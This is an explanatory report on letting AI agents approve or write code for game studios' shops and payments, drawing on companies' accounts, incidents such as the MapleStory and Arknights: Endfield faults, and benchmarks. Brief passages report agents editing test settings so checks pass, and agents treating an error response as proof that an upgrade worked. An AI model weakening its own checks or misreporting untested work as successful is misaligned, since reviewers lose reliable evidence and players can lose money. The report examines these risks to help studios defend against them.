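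In *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, Stark (2026) sets out six criteria for automatic approval at Ona, a company that sells this kind of tool. A change must have fewer than 1,000 lines and leave alone five areas, including database structure, login code and infrastructure. None of the criteria mentions money, so a one-line edit to the price of a gem pack would meet all six. North argues that size is a poor guide to risk, since a 12-line database change can stop a whole service while 3,000 lines of automatically generated code may be harmless.

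Two more companies report results. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, describes its system in *AI is approving our pull requests*. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* covers Customer.io, which makes messaging software.

| Account | What a person must still review | Share approved without a human reviewer | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Payments, authentication, data integrity, security, infrastructure | 58% | No reverts in 671 changes |
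| Wang, at Assembled | Billing, authentication, permissions, large changes | 43% | Reverts steady at 0.8% |
| North, at Rewind | Authentication, secrets, encryption, approval rules | About 40% | No reverts or incidents in the first two weeks |
| Stark, at Ona | Anything that fails one of the six criteria | Not stated | Faster approval, but no error figures |
| Bates, at Customer.io | Major design changes, infrastructure, breaking changes | Over 60% | No production incidents in more than 500 changes |
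| Intercom | Large or complex changes | Over 19% | No reverts in a pilot of more than 100 changes |

These are all companies' accounts of their own systems, and most cover only a few weeks or months. Rewind's share is high partly because many of its changes only update the version of an internal library that its engineers have already tested. Intercom also reports that teams reverted 0.53% of its AI-written server code and 5.39% of the code written by people. Those figures compare who wrote the code, not who reviewed it. Agents also drive over 93% of Intercom's changes, so the changes people still write themselves may be unusually difficult.

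The companies reduced human review in stages. Vercel's system first labelled changes without affecting them, then showed developers the labels, and later began approving changes. The company had decided beforehand to stop if reverts rose above 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate. North describes a week in which Rewind's AI reviewer gave verdicts that had no effect, so engineers could compare them with human decisions. Ona treats replacing the AI model as a major policy change, which needs a senior manager's approval.

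Wang found that Assembled's engineers shaped their changes to qualify for automatic approval, mostly by making them smaller and adding better evidence that they worked. The same incentive could lead someone to split a risky change into pieces that each look safe. Ona does not let developers classify their own changes, and Assembled tracks who uses automatic approval most, partly to find people gaming it.

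An agent can also weaken the checks themselves. If it edits the settings that control automatic tests, a passing result may be poor evidence that the code works. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examines changes that alter both a program and the systems that test or release it. Among outside contributors without special permissions, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower when the author was an agent. To avoid weakened checks, RADAR excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names. Rewind requires a person for any edit that affects who can approve later changes.

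### What game studios hand to AI

*Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on 20 interviews with people at game studios in the US and Europe, from solo developers to large publishers. Much of the work the interviewees described fits the light level of checking, though Ahmed does not classify it that way.

One studio used AI to draw a game idea in 16 art styles so that its marketing team could see which one players liked. An ugly picture does no harm in such a test because nobody intends to sell it. However, the studio is now making the game in the winning style, so a misleading test could have been expensive. In a case like this, the studio should spend its time checking how it ran the test.

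Another project converted graphics from an old file format to a new one. Conventional tools had converted half of the files, and AI could convert the rest, which were technically harder. An artist can compare each converted picture with the original, and the studio can undo any mistake if it keeps the old files.

Prototypes also need little review while only the team and a few testers play them. An executive at a small studio said that four weeks of work with AI produced a sample of a game that would normally take four months. The risk comes later, if the studio builds the real game on the prototype and the prototype's shop goes live with code that nobody has read.

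A product manager at a mobile studio used AI to write database queries. The studio's data tables were messy, and at first 70–80% of the queries failed. He listed the tables' quirks in a document for the model and added to it after each bad result. Over several months the failure rate fell to about 5%, and the studio began extending the method to the rest of the company.

Ahmed does not study payments, and the interviews contain no evidence on how often AI-written work caused faults after release. The improvements are mostly interviewees' reports about their own work.

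### Wrong numbers that look right

A query that only reads data can run without errors and still return the wrong number. It otherwise seems suited to light checking, because it cannot charge a player or delete an item, and somebody can run it again if it fails with an error message.

Suppose a studio asks for last month's revenue and the query counts purchases that were later refunded. The total might be 6% too high, which is well within the normal variation between months. The product manager's 5% includes only the failures he noticed, so he would have counted an error like this as a success.

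In another of Ahmed's interviews, the finance team at a mobile studio used to wait two or three days for analysts in another time zone to send figures. An employee got ChatGPT to write a script that fetches the data, and the team now updates its financial model at the press of a button. A similar error in this script would affect every update. Ahmed describes the information as accurate but reports no test of it. The analysts may also have caught odd results while preparing the figures, and the team no longer has that check.

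How much checking a query needs depends on what people will do with the answer. A designer curious about which hat is most popular can accept the occasional wrong result. If the studio will use a figure to set prices, plan hiring or report to investors, the query belongs at the standard level or above. Errors often come from misunderstanding the data, so testing the results may work better than reading the query. The finance team can run the script on a month that the analysts have already calculated, compare its revenue total with the payment provider's statement, and use the old and new methods side by side for a month or two before relying on the new one.

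### Small edits that reach money

Changes that look harmless because they are short or seem unrelated to payments can contain faults that aren't visible in the edited lines alone. In one of Intercom's trials, the AI reviewer objected to a one-line change of wording. Intercom's engineers assumed the objection was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a rule the software enforced elsewhere. Bates describes code that seemed to send only a user's activity record to an outside service. The record contained the user's whole profile, so the code would also have sent names and email addresses.

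Such an edit can most simply affect money in a game through a price table. In September 2026 Blizzard announced that its card game *Hearthstone* had sold a type of card pack for 10 Gold, an in-game currency, instead of 400. According to *Golden Perils in Praradise Packs* (2026), Blizzard would refund the 10 Gold and remove the packs, the cards from them, and any Arcane Dust, another in-game currency, that players had gained from those cards. Players who had already spent the dust could end up with a negative balance. Blizzard also offered every player a free cosmetic item to thank them for their patience. It did not say what caused the wrong price or whether AI was involved.

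An automatic rule could stop most errors of this size. It would compare each new price with the old one, or with similar packs if the item is new, and hold any price that is more than, say, 60% lower until a person confirms it. The *Hearthstone* price was 97.5% too low. Real sales would sometimes trigger the rule, but confirming one takes a few seconds.

Shared settings are harder to spot. An agent might correct the time zone in a game's event calendar without knowing that the shop uses the same setting to end its offers, so a double-gem weekend runs several hours too long. Two rules that are each correct can also lose money when combined. Maruccia's *GameStop fixes "infinite money" glitch in Switch 2 trade-in program* describes such a case at a chain of game shops in January 2026. A customer bought a console for about $415, then traded it in while buying a used game, which triggered a bonus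 that raised the console's trade-in value to $472.50. He repeated this and reportedly made about $600 before the company changed its rules.

A reviewer who read only the bonus or only the trade-in price might have approved it. A better check is an invariant, a rule that must hold after every operation. Here the rule would be that nobody can profit by buying an item and immediately selling it back. In a game with resale, a test can buy and immediately resell every item under every current promotion, and fail if the player ends up richer.

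One wrong symbol in a formula can make drop rates wrong. *MapleStory: Idle RPG*, a mobile game from the South Korean publisher Nexon, lets players redraw a character's abilities at random. Inven Global's *Nexon CEO Daehyun Kang Takes Direct Control of MapleStory* reports that players used paid currency for these redraws. Somebody had entered "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" in the formula, so the highest value could never appear for certain abilities. The error lasted from shortly after the game's launch on 6 November 2025 until 2 December, according to Digital Today. The team responsible then corrected it without telling players, and Nexon's management found out only in late January.

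Nexon eventually offered refunds for all purchases made between launch and 28 January 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Nexon to refund MapleStory Idle RPG players following pricing error*. The one-character error was one of several reasons. Inven Global also lists an attack-speed ability that did not work properly and a paid item whose odds Nexon had not disclosed, and the secret correction made players angrier. The refunds therefore do not measure the cost of the error alone.

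A simulation would probably have found the error before launch. If the highest value should appear in 1% of draws, the chance of never seeing it in 1,000 draws is about 1 in 23,000. A computer can make those draws in seconds and compare every result with the studio's published odds. The same comparison on live draws would have revealed the error soon after launch, but Nexon's chief executives admitted that the game had no real-time monitoring of its odds.

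Studios can combine these checks into one that runs on every change, however harmless it looks. A program opens a test copy of the shop, records the price and contents of every item, and simulates a few thousand draws from each random reward. It does this with the old code and the new code, using the same random numbers, and compares the results. If nothing differs, a change such as a new hat colour can ship without a person reading the code. If a price, quantity or drop rate has changed, the person responsible for the shop reviews the change with a list of the differences.

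The comparison finds errors only in the situations the program tests. To catch the time-zone error, the program would have to visit the shop on different dates, including the hours around the end of each offer. The comparison would also miss a drop rate that was already wrong before the change, because the old and new results would match. The studio still needs to compare its draws with the published odds and require a human reviewer for the files that hold prices and rewards. A language model's risk label is not enough for those files. Vercel's model labels 93% of changes to data integrity as high risk, so the other 7% could merge without anyone reading them.

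## How an in-game purchase works and where money is lost

A shop can show the right price and contents for every pack and still lose money, because each purchase passes through several systems after the player taps the buy button. The steps are easiest to follow on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. Google's guide to its billing library explains what a game must do at each step. The example here is a pack of 500 gems that costs $4.99.

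### From the offer to the last message

1. **Offer.** The game requests the pack's details from Google, including the price in the player's currency. The number of gems usually comes from the studio's own server, so someone who changes the price or the contents has to remember the other.
2. **Payment.** The player taps the pack, and the game opens Google's purchase screen. Google takes the money and issues a purchase token, a unique code for that purchase.
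3. **Verification.** The game passes the token to the studio's server, which checks with Google that the purchase is genuine.
4. **Grant.** The server adds 500 gems to the player's account. The gems are the player's entitlement, meaning what the game owes in return for the payment.
5. **Acknowledgement or consumption.** The server notifies Google that it has delivered the goods. For a permanent item such as a hat, it acknowledges the purchase. For gems, which players use up and buy again, it consumes the purchase, which also puts the pack back on sale to that player.

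The server has to verify purchases because players can alter the game on their own phones. Google's *Fight fraud and abuse* advises studios to check that nobody has used the token before and that the purchase belongs to the account claiming it. The server should also take the name of the pack from Google's record. If it relies on the phone for that, a player can pay for the smallest pack and claim the contents of the largest.

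Google refunds any purchase that the game does not acknowledge within three days. This protects players whose gems never arrived. But if the gems arrived and only the acknowledgement failed, the player gets $4.99 back and keeps the gems, because Google can't remove them from the studio's database.

The server should grant the gems first and acknowledge the purchase immediately afterward. A programmer might reverse the order to prevent such refunds, but if the server then crashes between the two steps, the player has paid for nothing and Google will no longer refund the money automatically.

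Some purchases also take hours or days to complete. A player may pay in cash by receiving a code and taking it to a physical shop. Google marks the purchase as pending until the cashier has the money, and the game must not grant anything before then. The game can receive notice of the purchase while it is still pending, so code that grants gems on any notice gives them to people who may never pay. A developer who always tests with a card that works at once will not see this fault. Google suggests looking for a sudden rise in cancelled purchases as a sign of it.

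A payment can also go through while the game is closed or the phone has no connection. Some players will therefore pay and receive nothing unless the game checks for outstanding purchases whenever a player opens or returns to it, as Google tells developers to do.

### Who loses, and who notices

| Fault | How it can happen | Who loses first | How it is likely to come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price or currency | Somebody types $0.49 for $4.99, or code treats yen as cents | The player if the price is too high, the studio if it is too low | Players complain about high prices but rarely about low ones |
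| Double charge | A studio's own payment page sends a payment again after a delay | The player | The player sees two charges |
| Forged or reused receipt | The server trusts the phone, or accepts an old token | The studio | The studio's grants exceed the store's sales |
| Payment without grant | The server fails, or the game never looks for outstanding purchases | The player | The player complains, often within minutes |
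| Grant without payment | Code treats a pending purchase as complete | The studio | Cancelled purchases rise |
| Wrong quantity | A player buys three packs in one transaction, and the code grants one | The player | The player complains |
| Double grant | The server handles the same purchase twice | The studio | The studio's grants exceed the store's sales |
| Refund without removal of the goods | The studio doesn't look for refunded purchases | The studio | Refunded players still have their gems |

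The studio's losses are harder to value than the players' because gems cost nothing to make. A free pack costs the studio a whole sale if the player would otherwise have bought one, but little if the player would never have bought another.

Taking goods back can also be expensive. Supercell's *Keycards Exploit* (2026) announced in August that players of its mobile game *Boom Beach* had used a fault to get more Keycards, an in-game item, than the company intended. Supercell released a mandatory update, banned some accounts temporarily and others permanently, and rolled back individual accounts to remove the Keycards and the progress gained with them. It is unclear from the announcement whether the fault involved purchases, but a studio that grants too many gems faces the same work.

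Google gives studios a list of purchases that were cancelled, revoked or reversed by a bank at the customer's request (a chargeback). It recommends removing any unused goods. If the player has already spent the gems, the studio can set the balance below zero and restrict play until the player makes up the difference. This is reasonable when someone spends the gems and then asks for the money back, but harsh on an honest player who got a refund only because the studio's server failed to acknowledge the purchase. The code should therefore record why each refund happened.

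### A retry that grants gems twice

Suppose a player buys a 500-gem pack. The server verifies the purchase and adds the gems, then crashes before consuming the purchase or sending a reply. When the player reopens the game, the game finds the outstanding purchase and sends its purchase token to the server again, as Google's guide recommends. The server checks with Google, which correctly confirms that the player has paid, and adds another 500 gems.

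| Event | Balance if the server only verifies the payment | Balance if it grants each token once |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 100 | 100 |
| The server grants the gems, then crashes | 600 | 600 |
| The game sends the token again | 1,100 | 600 |

The faulty code looks right to a reviewer because it verifies a payment and then adds gems. Checking whether Google lists the purchase as consumed would not help, because the server crashed before consuming it.

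The remedy is an idempotent grant, one that has the same effect whether the server handles the request once or several times. Google says that each token is globally unique and that a studio can safely use it as a primary key, a value that a database accepts only once in a given table. The server can then handle every request in the same way:

1. It confirms with Google that the purchase is genuine and paid for.
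2. In a single database transaction, it saves the token in a table of granted purchases and adds the gems. A database transaction is a group of edits that either all take effect or all fail.
3. If the database rejects the token as a duplicate, the server adds no gems and treats the purchase as delivered.
4. In both cases, it consumes the purchase if it has not already done so, and sends the game the current balance.

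Two common mistakes look almost the same as this code. A server might search for the token first and add the gems if it finds nothing. If two requests arrive together, both searches can finish before either request saves the token, and the player gets 1,000 gems. Or the server might save the token and add the gems in separate transactions. If it crashes after saving the token but before adding the gems, the player doesn't get the gems, and every later attempt fails because the token is already in the table.

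Double grants caused by ordinary connection problems may not cost much. If a shop sells 100,000 of these packs a month and grants 0.5% of them twice, it gives away 500 packs, worth about $2,500 at full price. The loss can grow quickly if players discover that closing the game at the right moment gives them free gems, because they can then cause the fault whenever they like.

### Apple and Steam

Apple's App Store keeps presenting an unfinished transaction to the game until the code marks it as finished. It does not automatically refund the purchase if the game fails to confirm delivery within three days, so a player whose gems never arrive remains out of pocket until the game delivers them or Apple agrees to a refund. Because the game will receive the same transaction repeatedly, the grant has to be idempotent there too.

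On Steam, the main store for PC games, the studio's server starts the transaction and supplies the item, amount and currency, so more of the pricing is in the studio's own code, where an agent could change it. After the player approves the transaction, the server sends another message to complete the payment. If the reply is lost, the server must check with Steam whether the payment went through before it grants the item or tries again.

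These differences make it risky to copy payment code from one store to another, even when the in-game shop looks identical to players. An agent asked to add Steam purchases to a mobile game could write code that mishandles Steam payments because it follows Google's rules.

### *Arknights: Endfield*: charges for other people's purchases

Some studios also sell to players without an app store. The Chinese developer Hypergryph did this when it released *Arknights: Endfield* on 22 January 2026. Players could pay with PayPal on a separate website or through the game's launcher, the program that installs and starts the game.

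Within minutes, PayPal accounts began to show charges for other players' purchases. PC Gamer's *New gacha game takes gambling to a whole new level* describes one account with ten purchases in four currencies. Another player bought a monthly pass for 7.34 Canadian dollars and then found a further charge, in a different currency, worth about 108 Canadian dollars.

Hypergryph published a timeline, which Siliconera's *Arknights* reproduces. All times are from the same day, in the time zone used in China:

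- 9:36 am: start of the period for which Hypergryph refunded all PayPal orders
- 9:58 am: first report from a player
- 11:05 am: Hypergryph switches off PayPal
- 6:20 pm: it finishes identifying the affected transactions
- 6:30 pm: it begins issuing refunds

The company later told the games site Eurogamer that the fault affected 3,429 orders and around 1,800 players. The orders came to about $80,000, and the largest was $5,289, according to GamesRadar+'s *Oops, Genshin Impact challenger Arknights*. Hypergryph refunded everyone in full and let them keep the goods.

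That is about $23 an order. If the orders arrived at a steady rate over the 89 minutes, players were losing around $900 a minute, and about $60,000 of the total came after the first complaint. At that rate, an alarm that switched off PayPal after ten minutes would have limited the total to about $9,000. The real rate probably varied, but the estimate shows why a payment system needs an automatic way to stop taking payments. Hypergryph took 67 minutes from first report to shutdown, which was fairly quick for people who had to read complaints, confirm the fault and agree to stop taking money on launch day.

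The refunded orders are only part of what the fault cost. Staff spent the day tracing transactions. PayPal was still unavailable in early February, so the studio presumably lost some sales from players who had no other convenient way to pay. It also had to persuade people that its shop was safe.

Hypergryph has given only a general cause. It blamed an error in payment processing that affected certain PayPal transactions, in a statement to Eurogamer that *Entwickler teilt mit, was der Grund hinter dem "PayPal-Gacha" von Arknights* (2026) quotes in German. In an earlier statement, reported in TechNode's *Hypergryph's Arknights* (2026), it mentioned mismatches between orders and the delivery of items. Hypergryph did not explain in either statement how one player's purchase reached another player's PayPal account.

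This Is Game SEA's *Hypergryph Confirms Cause of Missing Funds Issue in Arknights* says that Hypergryph attributed the fault to duplicate transaction requests. The other reports of Hypergryph's statement don't include this explanation, and duplicate requests alone would more likely charge the same person twice.

The cause is unconfirmed, but Appcharge's *What Endfield's Payment Incident Reveals About the Hidden Risk of DTC Monetization* offers an explanation that fits the symptoms better. It claims that the system did not firmly tie each payment authorisation to the player who gave it, so under heavy launch traffic it could use one player's authorisation for another's order. However, Appcharge sells payment services to game studios, and its source is an unnamed analysis that circulated in the Chinese payments industry. The article also mentions a player's screenshot showing charges of more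 than €13,000, while PC Gamer and Siliconera describe one showing about €1,302.

If Appcharge is right, an idempotent grant would not have prevented the fault, because it controls how often the game delivers goods, not whose account is charged. The studio would have needed a separate invariant that whoever places an order also pays for it. A developer making a single trial purchase would also have missed the fault, since it would occur only when several players were buying at once.

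### *MapleStory: Idle RPG*: paid items that did not work as described

In Nexon's *MapleStory: Idle RPG*, players did not always get what they paid for. The wrong symbol put the highest values out of reach. A player who had spent about $8,500 also complained, according to Kotaku, that paying to improve Attack Speed and Combat Power often increased his damage by 0%, although the game displayed an improvement.

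According to PocketGamer.biz's summary, Nexon told investors that the problem came from a coding error that applied the wrong probabilities or statistics to certain paid items. Such mistakes are common in programming, and these reports contain no evidence that anyone made this one on purpose. A wrong formula and a misleading display can both come from carelessness, though a player complaining on the Reddit forum that Kotaku used as its source called the game's behaviour "a systematic deception".

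The silence afterwards is harder to excuse. Nexon called the secret correction "a grave mistake", according to Sports Kyunghyang's *Nexon offers ‘full refunds of all post-launch payments’ amid probability controversy* (2026). The company said it would discipline the manager responsible, including by dismissal. Inven Global reported that one of Nexon's chief executives took direct charge of the division that makes the *MapleStory* games.

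The refund offer covered purchases back to the game's launch in November 2025. (Kotaku's article puts the launch in 2026, but the Nexon notice it quotes gives 2025.) Players had reportedly spent $100 million in the first 45 days, so the offer covered at least that much if the figure is right. None of these reports includes the total Nexon paid. It may be far lower, because players who accepted a refund lost their accounts, which gave those who still enjoyed the game a reason not to apply. If players reclaimed 10% of the $100 million, the refunds would come to $10 million, or 125 times the value of the faulty *Endfield* orders.

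None of the checks in the purchase flow would have revealed these faults. A player could pay the right price, receive the right amount of currency and spend it on a redraw that could never produce the best result, and the app store's records would still match Nexon's at every step.

Code that decides what a paid item does therefore needs the same level of checking as payment code. This includes the formula for a random draw, the effect of an upgrade, and the text that tells players what they are buying. To find this code, a studio can list everything players can buy with real money or premium currency and trace what happens when they use it.

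The rule covers some code that seems unrelated to payments. In a game that doesn't sell attack speed, a playtest may be enough to check the attack-speed formula. Once the shop sells an attack-speed upgrade, the same formula determines whether players get what they paid for. A new item in the shop can therefore mean that existing code needs more checking, even if nobody has edited it. The team should review the list of paid effects whenever the shop changes.

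The team can reserve the heavy checks, including two reviewers, for the combat functions that paid items affect, and keep the usual level for the rest. If paid and free upgrades share a function, that function gets the heavy checks.

None of the reports on *Endfield* or *MapleStory: Idle RPG* links the fault to AI-written code. The two cases show how much errors in this kind of code can cost, whether a person or an AI writes it, but not how often AI makes such errors.

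### Fines and court orders

A studio that charges someone wrongly will generally have to return the money, and regulators or courts may impose further costs. The Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon 11.6 billion won, about $8.9 million, for lowering some of the odds on Cubes without telling players, according to Sports Illustrated's *Nexon fined over drop rate manipulation in MapleStory*. Cubes were items sold in the original *MapleStory* that gave equipment random attributes. In November 2024, South Korea's Supreme Court also ordered Nexon to refund part of what one player had spent on the game, according to Kotaku.

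Those penalties were for concealment, so they are a poor guide to what an honest mistake would cost. A payment system that works as its designers intended can also break the law. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring Epic Games, the publisher of *Fortnite*, to pay $245 million for refunds. The regulator had accused Epic of using confusing buttons that led players into unwanted purchases, and of letting children buy things without their parents' consent.

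How a studio responds to a fault it finds probably also affects its legal costs. A South Korean civic group withdrew its complaint about *MapleStory: Idle RPG* after Nexon offered full refunds, Sports Kyunghyang reports. The case still attracted official attention. South Korea's games regulator later opened a centre to help players who had lost money on random items, according to Bizhankook's *Aftermath of Nexon's MapleStory Refund Crisis*.

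In the expected-loss calculation, most of these costs belong in u, the loss that a quick revert can't recover. A studio can still reduce these costs by telling players promptly and refunding them without waiting for complaints. That requires records of who paid, what they were owed and what they received. So even if an agent's change charges no one, it can make every later payment fault more expensive by deleting or overwriting those records.

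## How well AI writes payment code

Most published tests of AI-written payment code involve connecting a website to a payment provider. A game studio does similar work when it sells gems through its own web shop. None of the tests described here covers purchases through Google Play or Apple's App Store, so they are only an indirect guide for most mobile games.

### Stripe's test of complete integrations

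In March 2026 Stripe published a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, to find out whether agents can connect a business to its payment service by themselves. Liang and Ho, in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, describe 11 environments, each with the code, databases and scripts that a project of this kind might start from. The agent also gets test keys, which let it make pretend payments. There are three kinds of task:

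- Backend tasks change only the server, for example by moving data or upgrading to a newer version of Stripe's software.
- Full-stack tasks also change what customers see, and the agent has to operate the result in a web browser.
- Problem sets, which Stripe calls gyms, go deeply into one product, such as checkout or subscriptions.

In most tasks, a grading program uses the finished software and checks what happens. After a purchase, for instance, it can search Stripe's records for a matching successful payment. This is better evidence than reading the code, because code that looks right but fails to take the payment gets no credit.

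Stripe's staff chose hard tasks for AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four full-stack tasks, the kind the staff had expected agents to struggle with. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two problem sets. In one full-stack task, agents replaced an old card form with Stripe's newer checkout page, then bought something to prove that it worked. In one problem set, agents examined 20 finished checkout pages and correctly worked out more than 80% of the settings behind them, including products, quantities, shipping charges and tax.

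Liang and Ho write that "payments require 100% accuracy" and call a mostly correct integration a failure. A studio can't tell from an average score how often the whole integration was correct. An average of 92% over four tasks could mean three perfect results and one of 68%. If a checkout page has ten settings and an agent has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, all ten will be right only 11% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on the difficult pages, so the true share of fully correct pages may be higher, but it would still be far from 100%.

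### An error message taken for success

In one group of tasks, agents had to upgrade Stripe's software without changing how the server behaved. Some agents tested their work by asking the server about a customer they had made up. Stripe returned a 400 error, the standard code for an invalid request, because the customer didn't exist. The agents took this as proof that the upgrade worked and stopped there.

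The error shows only that the server can reach Stripe and pass on a refusal. The test never ran the code that reads a real customer's subscription, so it would not have caught the problem if the upgrade had broken that code. In a more successful attempt, the agent wrote scripts to create test data and used that data instead.

An agent could easily make the same mistake in a game. It could send the server a made-up purchase token, see the server reject it, and report that purchases work, even though the test never ran the line that adds gems. So when an agent reports that it has tested a payment change, the developer should ask whether any test purchase succeeded.

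Agents also got stuck in the browser. One accidentally selected the frame around the payment form, so its typing no longer reached the card fields. It gave up, though refreshing the page would have fixed the problem. Getting stuck wastes time but does less harm than a false success, because everyone can see that the task is unfinished.

A Stripe engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* considers validation the main limitation, rather than writing code.

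Stripe has a commercial interest in these results. It earns money when businesses connect to its service, so high scores help it, and it also offers tools to correct the agents' weaknesses. In the conference talk *Developer keynote*, Bu and Rajpurkar showed Claude Code recommending a way of handling subscriptions that Stripe had deprecated in 2019, without asking about the business's customers. When they gave Claude the same prompt with Stripe's tools connected, it asked where the customers lived and recommended an additional Stripe product to calculate their tax. The outdated recommendation is a real fault, but one staged demonstration can't show how much the tools usually help.

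### Newer models on another provider's tasks

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two models that Stripe named. Paddle, another payment company, has tested newer models on ten tasks, such as setting up prices, cancelling a subscription and handling webhooks (messages that the payment provider sends to a business's server). In the July 2026 edition of Paddle's *LLM benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 met 100% of the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 met 99% and GPT-5.5 met 98%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, met 81% overall and only 63% on keeping a business's subscription records in step with Paddle's. A studio that uses a cheap model for payment code should expect more faults.

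Paddle's criteria cover several faults that can lose a game shop money. The code must handle a repeated webhook without repeating its effect, avoid dividing yen by 100 as if they were cents, and let customers cancel only their own subscriptions. InfoQ reports practitioners' complaints that many evaluations leave out the first requirement, known as idempotency, so it is useful that Paddle's criteria include it.

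However, Paddle grades the text of the code, using pattern searches and another language model as a judge. It doesn't send the same webhook twice at the same moment, so it could miss code that looks idempotent but still grants a purchase twice. Paddle also gives each model a single attempt, so an agent that can run and correct its code may do better.

A benchmark needs a definite right answer to grade against, and its instructions usually state most of that answer. *Alipay-PIBench* (2026), which uses the Chinese payment service Alipay, has advanced tasks in which the application can already take payments and the agent must handle security, risks to funds and unusual cases. Even these tasks specify how payments should behave and which security constraints apply. High scores on such tests show that agents can follow payment rules, but are much weaker evidence that agents will notice a missing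 rule.

### Payments that go where nobody intended

David Benchi, who reviews large customers' payment systems for Stripe, thinks missing rules are the main problem. In Stripe's *Reading the signals* (2026), he describes code that runs and passes its tests but moves money in ways nobody in the business chose.

Benchi gives the example of a setting that sends every customer to another page after payment, including card customers who could have stayed on the same page. The setting is valid, but the code doesn't show whether the business wanted this or the agent picked it. He lists five signs that such a decision is missing. He doesn't describe the tests these businesses ran, so the last column of the table gives a likely explanation for each.

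| Sign | What the code did | Why an ordinary test could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Banks seemed to approve 43% of payments, when the true rate was above 90% | It kept retrying cards that could not succeed, such as expired ones | A test with an expired card ends in a refusal, as it should |
| Payments waited for an identity check that never came | It did not show customers the bank's check | The test card needed no check |
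| The business held customers' money with no order to match | It created the order from the customer's browser after the bank approved the payment, so closing the tab lost the order | The tester kept the tab open |
| Sellers' accounts became restricted and live sales were lost | It ignored Stripe's notices that an account needed attention | The test account was complete |
| The business refunded money it had earned | It ignored the notice, a day or two later, that a slow payment had succeeded | The tester paid by card and got an immediate answer |

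The 43% is low because the business counted each retry as a separate attempt. Suppose 100 players each try to buy a pack and the banks approve 92. If the code tries each of the other eight cards 15 times, the business will record 92 approvals in 212 attempts, or 43%. A studio that saw this number might blame its payment provider and switch to another, which wouldn't change the rate. Testing a single purchase can't reveal the fault because it appears only in the total.

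In the other four cases, a test could reveal the fault, but somebody would first have to think of the situation and decide what should happen. For example, if a player closes the browser after the bank approves the payment, the studio could either deliver the gems or release the money. An agent can write code for either choice. If nobody chooses, the player may have money held on their card and receive no gems, with no error in the studio's log.

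This is one adviser's experience, and Benchi mostly sees businesses that have already noticed a problem. He doesn't say how many he has reviewed or which of the five faults came from AI-written code. He acknowledges that human programmers who don't know payments could easily make the same mistakes. He recommends writing down the business's rules and automatically checking every version of the code against them.

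### Measured faults in AI-written applications

Researchers have measured what agents do when an instruction leaves a rule out. Tenzai, an AI security start-up, gave the same prompts to five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin), and each built the same three applications. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 results. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an AI system and letting it write the code.)

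The agents avoided some well-known faults. None of their applications had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker enter database commands through a form. But when the prompts did not require shop orders to be positive, four of the five agents allowed negative orders. Three allowed negative product prices.

In a game, a negative order can create money. If a hat costs 100 gems, an order for minus three hats costs minus 300 gems, and subtracting minus 300 from the player's balance adds 300. A test of an ordinary purchase would pass without revealing the fault. One line of code that rejects any quantity below one would prevent it, so the hard part is remembering to add that line.

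Tenzai researcher Ori David said that none of the agents was the winner (Holmes and McLaughlin, *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*). SecurityWeek mentions no comparison with human programmers, so the test doesn't show that people would have done better with the same prompts.

A test by DryRun Security is closer to games, because one of the two applications it had AI agents build was a racing game with multiplayer and saved progress. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked from realistic product descriptions without security guidance. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of their 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability.

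In the game, all three agents had the player's device send the server the player's balance, scores and unlocked items, and the server accepted them without checking. Players who altered those messages could have given themselves currency or got an item without paying. A studio could verify every payment with Google and still lose sales, because those players would have no reason to buy.

Another fault appeared in every finished version of the game. The agents wrote code to check who was logged in and used it for ordinary requests, but they didn't connect it to the separate channel for live messages. Since they already applied the rule to ordinary requests, stating it once in the prompt might not have been enough to make them apply it everywhere.

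DryRun sells the AI review tool that found these faults, and some of the faults may be harmless in practice. The number of issues remaining in the three finished games (eight, seven and six) is more informative than the share of pull requests with any vulnerability.

Missing permission checks are also common in a larger sample. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) classifies 339 of 1,186 vulnerabilities as broken access control, which means the software doesn't properly check whether a user is allowed to do something. These vulnerabilities affected 64% of the applications. In a game shop, one might let a player spend another player's gems.

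The software an agent builds on also affects how secure its code is. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to build the same web application and left the security choices open. They ran 12 sessions across two codebases and tried 33 attacks on the finished code. The overall scores depended mostly on the web framework, the ready-made code the application was built on. A studio may therefore get safer code by giving its agents a well-tested purchase library than by switching to a different agent.

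### Do newer models write safer code?

The Agent Security League, a benchmark run by the code-security company Endor Labs, has scores for more recent models. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) explains that it uses 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects in which someone once fixed a security fault. The benchmark removes the affected feature, and an agent has to write it again. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and a hidden set checks whether it is secure.

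In April 2026 the best security score was 17.3%, and Compagna concluded that agents were getting better at writing code that worked but not code that was safe. That conclusion no longer holds for newer models. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code in 87.2% of tasks and code that was also secure in 37.4% (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). GPT-6 Astra reached 82.1% and 34.1%, Compagna (2026) reports in a separate article.

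The best security score has therefore doubled in about five months, but more than half of the leading model's working solutions still failed a security test. This failure rate can't be applied to all AI-written code, because every task comes from a feature that programmers once got wrong, which makes the tasks harder than average, and few of them involve payments. The gap between the two scores is the useful result for a studio, because all of those insecure solutions would have passed tests of whether the feature works.

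### The $1.78 million loss at Moonwell

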